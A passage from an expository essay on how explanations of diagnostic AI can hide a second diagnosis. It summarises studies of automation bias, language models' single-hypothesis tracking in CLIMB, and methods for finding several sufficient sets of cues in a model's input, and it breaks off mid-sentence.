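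A bigger obstacle to applying this result to the fictional patient is that the experiment included no cases in which an early diagnosis was correct but incomplete. Each of the students' cases had one right answer, and the misleading detail pointed away from it. The patient does have pneumonia, so a doctor who settles on it early is right but has only part of the diagnosis.

### When a machine marks one region

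Researchers have used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, to study what happens when a machine supplies the first finding. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew tested this with 163 people, nearly all recruited online, in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024). Participants looked for a T among Ls, behind visual noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T, and none contained more than one.

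One group saw no marks. The other two groups sometimes saw a red circle around one of the letters. In displays with a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Otherwise it surrounded an L.

| Marks | Found the T when the circle was on it | Found the T when the circle was elsewhere | Found the T overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63% |
| Right 75% of the time | 89% | 42% | 78% |
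| Right 25% of the time | 84% | 62% | 67% |

The more reliable marks helped participants find more Ts overall, but made them miss more of the Ts that were not circled. Out of 100 Ts, the circle would surround 75, and participants would find about 67 of those instead of 47. They would find only 10 or 11 of the remaining 25, instead of 16. The less reliable marks did not have this drawback. When there was no T to find, people with the more reliable marks gave up after 3.3 seconds if they saw a circle, compared with 4.4 seconds for people who never saw any marks. They also gave up sooner when no circle appeared (3.5 seconds), so part of the change was that they searched less in general.

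This habit was partly reasonable too. With the more reliable marks, 125 of the 300 displays had a circle around an L, and 25 of those 125 (20%) also had a T elsewhere. With the less reliable marks, 75 of 175 such displays (43%) had a T elsewhere. When Moher and colleagues asked participants to estimate these chances, their average answers were 23% and 37%. People had noticed how reliable the marks were and adjusted their effort to match. An accurate diagnostic model could have the same effect on doctors, who would learn from experience that they seldom find anything important outside the area it highlights.

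Wrong marks can affect how people judge what they see as well as where they look. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, trained people without medical backgrounds to find masses in mammograms. When the software marked an empty area, participants missed more cancers elsewhere and were more likely to judge the cancers they did find to be benign. A mild warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer made no difference. In a second experiment, a stronger warning, which said that the marks were often incorrect and that participants should ignore them, reduced misses when a mark was wrong. When only a tenth of the images contained a cancer, which is closer to the rate in real screening but still far above it, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

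In all these experiments, the harm came from a mark in the wrong place. But the fictional patient's explanation marks a real abnormality and leaves out another. Moher and colleagues' participants never faced that situation, because a correctly marked T was always the only T, so they lost nothing by stopping there.

Radiologists may also assume that good software would have found anything else. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examines the detection of aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can be fatal if they burst. Many readers in the study trusted that the manufacturer must have designed the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. This resembles the belief that an explanation lists every cause, which stopped the doctor in the earlier example from ordering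 a kidney scan.

Software can counteract satisfaction of search when it marks the additional findings too. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of cancers that have spread to the liver, suggests that marks helped readers who might otherwise have overlooked further tumours after finding an obvious one. In *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), three readers examined bone X-rays with and without a model that reports fractures along with other findings. With the model, their correct detections rose from 12 to 26 out of 42 for arthritis and from 3 to 14 out of 21 for soft-tissue swelling, but stayed at 4 out of 9 for dislocated joints. False alarms for arthritis and swelling increased slightly. Only 14 of the X-rays showed arthritis and 7 showed swelling, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the improvement is what one would expect if readers had mostly failed to look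 for these findings.

### Clinicians who see predictions and explanations

The best-known trial of explanations with clinicians appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. Its 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) or more than one of these. A model scored each condition, and about half of the participants also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

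The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which should have alerted anyone who expected the lungs to be highlighted. Without a model, clinicians judged 73% of the conditions correctly. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

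| | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and this could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore provides little evidence that clinicians will spot a bad model from its explanations. It also provides no evidence that explanations of a good model reduce average accuracy.

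An average like this could hide missed second conditions. The Hospitalist reports that the main outcome was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, which combines missed conditions with false alarms. The clinicians also had to judge each of the three conditions by name, so they couldn't forget to consider heart failure. Nothing on the fictional patient's screen prompts a doctor to consider the kidney.

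Other studies of explanations have also measured overall accuracy or trust. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which areas had influenced the model, a further gain too small to be significant. For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, half of whom trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. The physicians rated a box around the abnormality combined with a written report highest, including for completeness. These ratings measure how complete an explanation seems to the reader, and an explanation that omits one infection might well seem complete.

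The closest evidence on omissions comes from *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later study by members of the group behind the 2023 trial. In it, 259 clinicians diagnosed and treated patients who could have any combination of the same three conditions. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, some clinicians saw the model's scores for all three conditions. For the others, the program withheld scores that were likely to mislead, almost all of them wrong, and showed a notice that the model was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the conditions whose scores were likely to mislead.

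| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld, with a notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who saw the notice missed about as many needed treatments as those who saw a misleading score, even though they had to confirm before starting that the model might or might not predict that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

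Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Both reasons could apply to an explanation that mentions only the shadow. Such an explanation might do more harm than the notice, because it gives the doctor no sign that anything is missing. It might also do less, because it doesn't draw attention to the missing information as a notice does. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger, since the lay participants who judged the faulty clocks paid little attention even to absences stated in words.

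The study has other limits as a guide to the fictional patient. The clinicians saw scores but no explanations. The count of missed treatments included patients with only one condition, so it does not show how often clinicians treated one disease and overlooked another. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may have contributed to the later misses. Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by only 2 among those who had, although the researchers did not test whether this difference was significant.

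### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies showed clinicians a correct explanation that named one of a patient's two conditions and then counted how often they missed the other. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes almost exactly this situation in an invented example from breast imaging: a radiologist and an AI system agree on a suspicious lesion in the left breast, and the radiologist stops searching and misses a cluster of suspicious calcium specks in the right. Even the effect of computer-generated marks on how radiologists search has had little study, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*.

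The missing comparison matters because the doctor would probably have found the shadow without the model. If finding a shadow makes doctors less likely to look at the urine result, that will happen whether or not a model points the shadow out. The explanation accounts only for any additional misses. It could cause some by making the doctor more confident in the pneumonia diagnosis, or because the doctor assumes the urine result is normal when the model doesn't mention it. The experiments with reliable marks and withheld scores make both effects plausible and suggest they could be large enough to matter. They don't support a precise figure for explanations, or the claim that a doctor with a one-cause explanation does worse than a doctor with no model.

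A direct test would use patients with two conditions and show every doctor the same alarm, but give only half the doctors a one-cause explanation. The doctors would need to write down their own diagnoses, because a checklist would remind them of the second condition. If the explanation raised the share of missed second conditions from 31% to 42%, the increase Jabbour and colleagues found for treatments, researchers would need about 300 independent readings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

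## Language models that stop at one diagnosis

The explanation methods described so far run separately from the diagnostic model and analyse a score it has already produced. A language model can read a record, make a diagnosis and write out its reasons in a single piece of text. Suppose a language model reads the fictional patient's record and answers that the patient has pneumonia, because of the fever and the shadow on the X-ray. The kidney infection could be missing for two reasons, and the doctor can't tell from the answer which one applies. The model might list the infection if asked for every disease the record supports, in which case only the explanation left it out. Or the model might not list it even then, in which case the explanation accurately reports an incomplete diagnosis.

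*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list every condition a patient had, so the instructions gave no reason to leave one out for brevity. It is the most detailed test so far of whether language models find a second disease.

### Patients with one to four conditions

CLIMB's invented patients come from ePOCT+, a decision algorithm for sick children in primary care, and DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. Each DDXPlus patient is a child or adult with one of 49 diseases that can involve a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing.

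A program draws one to four diseases, favouring common ones and ones that tend to occur together. For ePOCT+, these tendencies come from about 37,000 real consultation records. Each DDXPlus patient has only one disease, so the researchers used a language model's estimates instead. The program then merges the findings for each disease into one record. It starts again if the findings contradict each other or if any disease has no finding of its own. Finally, it adds one or two unrelated complaints. Each source supplied 200 patients for each number of diseases.

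In one setting, the model receives the full record. In the other, it receives the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and can ask up to 20 questions of a simulated patient played by another language model. In both settings, it chooses from a list of possible diseases and is told that the patient may have several. In the interview setting, it is also instructed not to stop after finding one likely diagnosis.

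The six models were GPT-5.6, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma-4. An answer was exact if it contained every condition the patient had and nothing else. No model gave an exact answer in more than 10% of interviews from either source, averaged over patients with one to four conditions. The table shows the share of exact answers for GPT-5.6 and for a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each finding.

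| Conditions | GPT-5.6, DDXPlus interview | GPT-5.6, full DDXPlus record | GPT-5.6, full ePOCT+ record | Classifier, full DDXPlus record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% | 24% | 91% |
| 3 | under 1% | 3.5% | 12% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.5% | 10% | 79% |

The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on about 80,000 patients from the same program. Its results show that the records contain enough information to identify most sets of diseases, but not that a doctor would do as well.

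The exact score also penalizes extra diagnoses as much as missing ones. GPT-5.6 scored poorly even when the patient had only one condition, largely because it added diseases the patient didn't have. For the fictional patient, an extra diagnosis might lead to an unnecessary scan, while a missing one could lead to the loss of a kidney, so the share of true conditions found is more informative. When the models had the full record, that share, averaged over the six models on DDXPlus, fell from 89% with one condition to 55% with four. In interviews, it fell from 70% to 32%.

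### Where the second diagnosis goes missing

A model could miss a disease because it asked the wrong questions or because it misread the answers. To separate these, Kesmen and colleagues created 168 patients with two respiratory diseases each. GPT-5.6 chose questions from a fixed list of 49, and so did a decision tree, a program that picks whichever question most reduces the uncertainty about the diagnoses. GPT-5.6 and a classifier then diagnosed the patients from each set of answers:

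| Answers available | Exact pairs, GPT-5.6 | Exact pairs, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5.6's questions | 14% | 46% |
| From the tree's questions | 23% | 73% |
| To all 49 questions | 26% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 asked worse questions than the tree, although it nearly always asked all 20 and the tree needed fewer than eight on average. But most of the loss came from how GPT-5.6 used the answers, because even with every answer available, it identified fewer pairs than the classifier did from the answers to GPT-5.6's questions.

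In another experiment, the patient's opening complaints strongly affected which disease the model found. Each of 195 patients had two equally severe diseases, and GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, with the opening complaints coming from a different disease each time. It found the disease behind the opening complaints 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. It named both in 17% of interviews and only the disease behind the opening complaints in 47%. Gemma-4 showed a smaller gap (58% against 41%). If this carries over to the fictional patient, mentioning a cough before a pain in the side could determine which infection the model finds.

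Early stopping, one explanation for satisfaction of search in people, does not account for these misses. On DDXPlus, GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions. Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20. After each answer, a fresh copy of the model listed the diagnoses that the conversation so far supported. After 20 questions, the lists contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

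Waiting did help in a different test. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed findings one at a time to nine models, which could wait or commit to a diagnosis. Each patient had one disease. Among cases where a model had committed too early, making it wait until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points. The results probably differ because these findings arrived in a fixed order whatever the model did, whereas in CLIMB the model chose its own questions and could use the extra time to keep asking about the lungs.

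CLIMB's third experiment varied the symptoms GPT-5.6 was given at the start of an interview. The model interviewed each of 97 patients twice, starting both times with a finding from the first disease and two more symptoms. In one interview, those two symptoms belonged only to the first disease, and in the other, they were common to both diseases. GPT-5.6 named the second disease in 37% of interviews without the shared symptoms and 51% with them. But the share in which it named both diseases rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be due to chance. More than half of the increase in naming the second disease came from answers that left out the first.

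### Diagnoses as rivals

Kesmen and colleagues call this pattern single-hypothesis tracking. The model forms a working diagnosis from the opening and bases its questions on it, so another diagnosis can gain support only by taking it from the first.

The fictional patient shows why this is a mistake. Pneumonia and a kidney infection should have separate probabilities, and both can be close to 1 because the patient can have both. A model that instead divides a total of 1 among all the diseases on its list treats them as if only one could be present. Once the model has seen the shadow, it gives pneumonia 0.95 and all the other diseases share 0.05. If the infected urine then raises the probability of a kidney infection to 0.50, the probability of pneumonia must fall to 0.50 or less, although nothing in the record counts against it. If the model names only diseases with more than half of the total,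 it can never name two.

This goes further than explaining away. In the earlier example, learning of the pneumonia returned the probability of a kidney infection to its starting value of 0.10. Here, learning of the pneumonia lowers that probability to 0.05 or below before the model has seen the urine result.

It also makes further questions look pointless. With 49 equally likely diseases, the uncertainty is log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits. Once one disease has a probability of 0.95, the most that any question can be expected to reveal is

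−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.05 log₂ 48 ≈ 0.57 bits,

about a tenth of the original uncertainty. A model that chose questions by this measure would have little reason to ask about the urine.

Kesmen and colleagues offer this as an idealised comparison, not a description of what happens inside a language model. It does lead to a testable prediction that a model treating each disease separately would not miss one because the patient also had another. Using the answers to the tree's questions, GPT-5.6 named a disease 81% of the time when the patient had only that disease, and 70% of the time when the patient also had another. The classifier's rate fell only from 93% to 90%. With all the answers available, GPT-5.6's rate fell from 86% to 77% and the classifier's from 96% to 93%, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

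The experiment on opening complaints adds little further evidence that diagnoses compete. If finding one disease had no effect on finding the other, rates of 65% and 32% would put both in about 21% of answers. Both appeared in 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 22%, which includes 21%. There is stronger evidence that the opening complaint influences the diagnosis than that diagnoses compete.

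### Reasoning settings and newer models

CLIMB creates its patients by combining separate records, but two diseases in one person may not look like the sum of their findings. Most of the six models are small or built for speed. The most important limit is that all six ran with their reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. Kesmen and colleagues restricted it partly because of cost and partly because of earlier evidence that reasoning does not prevent errors in long conversations.

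Other studies disagree about whether reasoning would help. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models a clinician's list of possible diagnoses that omitted the right one. With this list, GPT-5 left out the right diagnosis 10.4 percentage points more often without reasoning, and 1.7 to 4.4 points more often at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that seven models committed before the evidence was sufficient more often with reasoning on than off. With reasoning on, each did so in at least 94% of cases.

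Newer models diagnose single diseases well. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) tested 31 models on 333 interactive cases written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of them, GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, and GPT-5.6, which did badly in CLIMB, in 86.2%. The two tests differ in several ways, including the reasoning setting. One difference is that each KlinikeBench case has a single target diagnosis, so a model can score well there and still miss most second diseases.

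These models are less reliable at the whole assessment. None passed more than 30% of the KlinikeBench cases when it also had to ask every essential question and order the required tests. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 families of models, and the best result was 23.4% when a consultation had to pass on clinical decisions, communication and use of tools. Neither benchmark isolates patients with two conditions, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do much better than GPT-5.6 on CLIMB.

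Some weaknesses in gathering evidence appear across many models. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases and made them request each test result. The models obtained 57% of the available information in the first round but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that guide treatment became available. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions, and five leading models still picked an answer 53% to 82% of the time. Instructions to be cautious reduced this but did not stop it.

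### Checking the reasons a model writes

A well-argued explanation is weak evidence that the diagnosis is complete. In Braitsch and colleagues' study, 91% of the reasoning texts from models that exposed their full reasoning met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, but average accuracy across all the models was 56%. A text can coherently explain the results a model requested without mentioning any that the model didn't request.

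A model's explanation can be well written even if the stated reasons did not produce its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify only what an explanation states, so testing the explanation's link to the answer requires changing the input. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran this kind of test on six models, most of them small or older, using 150 exam questions. The researchers took the clinical concepts each model listed as the basis for its answer and deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23% of the deletions changed the answer.

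They describe the other concepts as cited but unused, but that conclusion does not follow if the evidence is redundant, as it is for the fictional patient. Redundancy might also explain why deletions changed right answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%), since an easy question probably contains several clues to the same answer.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes a test whose results are harder to explain by redundancy. The test changes a clinically meaningful detail and checks both the answer and the written reasoning. For about 73% of the edits, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not reflect the change. Two clinicians who reviewed the edits judged that keeping the answer was usually defensible. But a doctor can't learn anything about a patient's urine from reasoning that reads the same whether the urine is infected or clean.

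Hiding findings in combinations can reveal more than hiding them one at a time. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) hid combinations of findings from five open models to look for interactions between findings. Medically trained reviewers judged 11 of 130 sampled interactions invalid, including some in which "no recent travel" made an asthma attack seem more likely. Testing single findings would have caught none of the 11, and testing pairs would have caught four. The sample came from a search that tested groups of up to three findings, so testing larger groups might reveal more invalid interactions.

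This audit can miss errors when a patient has two diseases. It measures how strongly a model prefers one diagnosis over its closest competitor. When evidence for another disease lowers that preference, the audit counts the effect as a conflict between alternatives. The reviewers judged none of the 40 conflicts they checked to be invalid. Treating diagnoses as alternatives is reasonable for DDXPlus, where each patient has one disease, but in the fictional patient, a model would be wrong to treat infected urine as evidence against pneumonia.

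### What asking again can recover

The lists that fresh copies of the models made during CLIMB's interviews give a rough idea of how often the model itself lacks the second diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues examined 216 interviews by four open models where the patient had another disease as severe as the one that opened the conversation. In 46% of them, the other disease was on none of the lists made before the model stopped asking questions. In the rest, it was on at least one list, so asking the model for every diagnosis the conversation supported might have recovered it. This is a generous estimate of how many could be recovered, because the lists vary by chance and a disease can be on one list but missing from the next.

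A better explanation cannot reveal a diagnosis the model never made, because even a complete explanation would contain only the pneumonia. Telling the model to look for other diseases is not enough either, since CLIMB's interview instructions already did that. A doctor who mentions the pneumonia when asking for a second opinion may make the model even less likely to name the other disease. In Lopez and colleagues' study, giving models a clinician's list that lacked the right diagnosis made them an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it.

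Starting again from the other finding is more promising. In 65% of interviews, GPT-5.6 found the disease that the interview opened with, so running both interviews and combining the answers would have found each disease at least that often, but also produced more wrong diagnoses. For the fictional patient, this would mean a separate query that begins with the infected urine. Someone would first have to notice the urine result, or a program would have to start a query from every abnormal finding in the record.

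## Finding every sufficient set of cues

Restarting a search is easier when a diagnostic model gives a score instead of a written answer. A program can hide the cues it has already found, run the model again and check whether the alarm still sounds. For the original model, one extra run with the shadow hidden still gives a score of 0.95, so the rest of the record must contain another sufficient set. But real records hold hundreds of values, and sufficient sets can share cues, so finding every set is much harder.

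### Hiding one set and searching for the next

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a general method called sufficient input subsets. The method hides a cue by replacing it with its average value in the data. For the fictional patient, a normal result can replace the hidden cue.

Suppose the model now gives 0.95 only if the patient has a fever together with a shadow or infected urine, and 0.10 otherwise. The patient has all three cues, so the minimal sufficient sets are {fever, shadow} and {fever, urine}. The program takes three steps:

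1. It removes the cues one at a time, always choosing the cue whose loss lowers the score least, until none are left.

2. It puts them back in reverse order until the score reaches the alarm threshold of 0.5. The cues it has put back form the first set.

3. It hides that set and repeats the first two steps on the remaining cues. It stops when the remaining cues can no longer set off the alarm.

Removing either the shadow or the urine first costs nothing. If the program happens to start with the urine, the first step looks like this:

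| Cues left | Score |
|---|---|
| fever, shadow, urine | 0.95 |
| fever, shadow | 0.95 |
| fever | 0.10 |
| none | 0.10 |

Putting back the fever leaves the score at 0.10, and then putting back the shadow raises it to 0.95, so the first set is {fever, shadow}. The program hides both. Only the urine remains, and without the fever the score is 0.10, so the search ends. The method never reports {fever, urine} because it has already hidden the fever.

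Carter and colleagues call a collection of sets complete if the leftover cues cannot produce the same decision. The collection here meets that definition but still omits the kidney infection. They keep the sets separate because otherwise the list could become too long to compute or read. The method works well when the sufficient sets share no cues. It finds both infections under the original model, and in one beer review it found three separate groups of words that each led a neural network to predict a good aroma.

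Hiding one cue at a time would recover the missing set. Any other minimal sufficient set must lack the fever or the shadow, because a larger set containing both would not be minimal. The program can hide only the fever and search again, then hide only the shadow and search again. The first search finds nothing, and the second finds {fever, urine}. Repeating this for every new set eventually finds them all, provided that extra evidence never lowers the score. However, this method requires more searches. If each set has ten cues, the first set leads to ten new searches, and each of those may lead to ten more.

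That proviso matters because Carter and colleagues use a looser meaning of "sufficient". They call a set sufficient if it produces the output when all other cues are hidden, whereas the earlier definition requires it to produce the output whatever the other cues are. The two definitions give the same result for the fictional patient. They would differ for a model that lowers its score after a positive virus test, because the shadow might set off the alarm when the virus result is hidden but not when it is positive. The image methods below also use the looser definition.

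### Searching combinations of image patches

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) look for several sufficient sets at once. They divide a photograph into 49 patches and call a group of patches sufficient if the classifier, seeing only that group, keeps at least 90% of its original confidence. Testing every possible group would take 2⁴⁹ runs, so they use beam search, which follows only the most promising groups.

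The search starts with the patches weighted highest in a heat map, 15 of them in the widest version. It adds other highly weighted patches to each one, keeps the 15 groups with the highest confidence, and continues adding patches until groups reach the 90% mark. A structured attention graph shows the results, with the sufficient groups at the top and lines leading down to smaller groups, each with one patch removed and its new confidence shown.

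In about 80% of the 50,000 photographs, the search found a sufficient group of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image. The number of different groups per photograph is less certain, because two of the paper's tables disagree. These are the figures for the widest search:

| Patches that two groups may share | One group | Two | Three | Four | Five | Stated mean | Stated mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
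| None | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1.87 | 2 |
| At most one | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 4.51 | 3 |

If 79% of photographs have one group, the most common number cannot be two. The percentages in the first row imply a mean of about 1.2, not 1.87. Either one table is wrong or the two describe different sets of photographs. Shitole and colleagues rely on the means when they conclude that images tend to have about two separate explanations. The percentages support the weaker claim that roughly a fifth of images have more than one.

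The results of a later test of the same software fit the percentages better. With its default settings and a different classifier, the software found more than one separate group in 30% of 3,923 photographs, and the most common number of groups was again one.

The search also depends on the heat map that guides it. If the map gives the second region very little weight, the search may never test it. Shitole and colleagues also tested every combination of the ten highest-weighted patches, up to a fixed size. Because this method ignored the rest of the image, it found several separate groups in only about 11% of photographs, compared with 18% for the widest beam search.

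### Ranking pixels and moving a searchlight

The later test is from *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023), which introduces a rival program, MULTEX. It needs only the classifier's outputs and has no fixed grid.

MULTEX first ranks pixels using ReX, a method that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues describe in full in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2026). ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles, hides them in every combination and notes which combinations leave the label unchanged. It then cuts the useful rectangles into smaller ones and repeats the test. By default, it runs this process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results.

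The ReX ranking approximates a score for each pixel, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. This score gives each of the patient's two infections 1, because each is enough alone, whereas the responsibility score in the section on sufficient reasons gave each 1/2, because the other could replace it. A backup cause therefore doesn't lower a cue's rank, which makes the ranking suitable for finding every cause.

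MULTEX then shows the classifier only a circle of pixels at a random place. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, the program widens the circle a few times, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with higher scores. Once the label appears, the program rebuilds the circle's contents pixel by pixel, starting with the highest-scoring, and stops as soon as the label returns. It repeats this from other starting points and keeps the largest collection of these pixel sets that do not overlap more than the user allows.

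Chockler and colleagues compared the two programs on the 3,923 photographs, allowing no overlap:

| Program | Requirement for a sufficient set | Photographs with more than one set |
|---|---|---|
| Patch search | at least 90% of the original confidence | 1,166 (30%) |
| MULTEX | original label and at least 90% of the original confidence | 1,871 (48%) |
| MULTEX | original label only | 3,590 (92%) |

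Dropping the confidence requirement nearly doubled the share of inputs with several sufficient sets, so a claim that a model "usually has several reasons" means little without the confidence threshold. For a diagnostic model, the natural threshold is the score that triggers an alert.

The additional sets are not always sensible. In a photograph that a classifier labelled "tennis racket", MULTEX found two sufficient areas that included part of the racket and a third that contained part of the player's shorts. The area with the shorts gave slightly higher confidence (0.25) than either area with the racket (about 0.23). *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues) also found that image classifiers can assign high confidence to patterns that look like nonsense to people. An engineer would want to know about the shorts, but a doctor shown the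 medical equivalent, such as a marker in the corner of an X-ray, might waste time looking for a disease there.

MULTEX would need changes before it could search a patient's record. A searchlight makes sense in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but a urine result has no natural neighbours in a database. Chockler and colleagues also assume that hiding one pixel doesn't change the others, and warn that this assumption may give inaccurate results for tables of data.

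### Reading sufficient causes off an equation

*Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2021) applies a method called CLEAR *Image* to chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. For each X-ray, an image generator produces a version without the disease. CLEAR *Image* divides both versions into matching segments, swaps segments between them in many combinations and runs the classifier on the resulting images. It then fits a logistic equation, which adds a fixed amount for each diseased segment and converts the total into a probability.

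In their example, the healthy version has a total of −4.9, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^4.9), or about 0.01. White and colleagues call a segment a sufficient cause if restoring it alone raises the probability above 0.99, which requires a total above 4.6. Segment 9 has a coefficient of 11.7:

−4.9 + 11.7 = 6.8.

This passes the threshold and gives a probability of about 0.999. Segment 11 passes too, so its coefficient must be above 9.5. Each segment is enough alone, so the program reports the X-ray as overdetermined.

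The same X-ray shows how a strict threshold can hide other sets. The program had to replace four segments (4, 9, 11 and 12) to change the label from "effusion" to "healthy". If any one of the four had been left diseased, the label would have stayed "effusion". At the ordinary cut-off between the labels, segments 4 and 12 can therefore each support the diagnosis without the other three, although they may need other parts of the image. The list of sufficient causes omits them because neither reaches the 0.99 threshold alone.

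White and colleagues found overdetermination in 17% of the X-rays. A broader definition that counted any image with more than one minimal sufficient set would give a much higher figure. Replacing a single segment changed the label in only 17% of images (the match with the first figure is a coincidence), so no single segment was necessary in the other 83%. If diseased segments only ever raise the score, those images must have had at least two minimal sufficient sets, because with only one, replacing any of its segments would have changed the label.

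These percentages show that models often have more than one reason for an output, which supports the first premise. They don't measure how often a model has evidence of two diseases, or how often its reasons call for different treatments. The researchers chose X-rays labelled only with pleural effusion, so several sufficient segments usually meant several patches of the same fluid. Likewise, several sufficient areas in a photograph of a peacock are mostly parts of one peacock.

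An equation can also represent sets that share a cue. White and colleagues tested this on artificial images that counted as diseased if they contained a square together with either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. The fever case has the same structure, and an equation for it could be

total = −9 + 8 × fever + 4 × shadow + 4 × urine,

with an alarm when the total is above 0. Fever with either finding gives 3, while the two findings without fever give −1. Anyone who tries the combinations will find both {fever, shadow} and {fever, urine}. By default, though, CLEAR *Image* lists only causes that consist of one segment, so a user would have to work out these pairs from the equation.

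A simple equation fails for another plausible model. Suppose the alarm needs either a cough and a shadow, or pain in the side and infected urine. The amounts for the cough and shadow must together exceed the threshold, as must those for the pain and urine, so all four must add up to more than twice the threshold. But the cough and urine together must not exceed it, nor must the pain and shadow, so the same four amounts must add up to no more than twice the threshold. No amounts can meet both conditions. The equation would need extra terms for pairs of cues, which White and colleagues did not include when they fitted theirs to the X-rays. They compare the equation's predictions with the classifier's outputs, which can reveal a bad fit.

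### Checking cues in pairs

Ordinary Shapley values were the same whether the model needed one infection or both. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues separate these cases in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (2023) by calculating how much one cue contributes when another is already present. To calculate the urine's contribution when the shadow is present, they use the Shapley formula given earlier but sum only over groups that contain the shadow. With the patient's two cues, the only such group is {shadow}, and its weight is 1/2. Under the original model, adding the urine to the shadow changes nothing, so the value is (0.95 − 0.95)/2 = 0. Under the model that needs both infections, it is (0.95 − 0.10)/2 = 0.425.

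Masoomi and colleagues call two cues mutually redundant if each has a value of 0 when the other is present. When a model judged the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" to be negative, their method identified "worst" and "awful" as such a pair. It also found a one-sided case, in which "surprisingly" lost its influence when "worst" was present, but not the other way around.

The pairwise check also works for the fever case. The urine adds nothing to any group that already contains the shadow, and the shadow adds nothing to any group that contains the urine. But the check misses alternatives made of several cues. In the model with a cough and pain in the side, the urine can still matter when the shadow is present, as long as there is no cough, so the check does not mark the two as redundant. Three ways of reaching the same alarm therefore defeat different methods:

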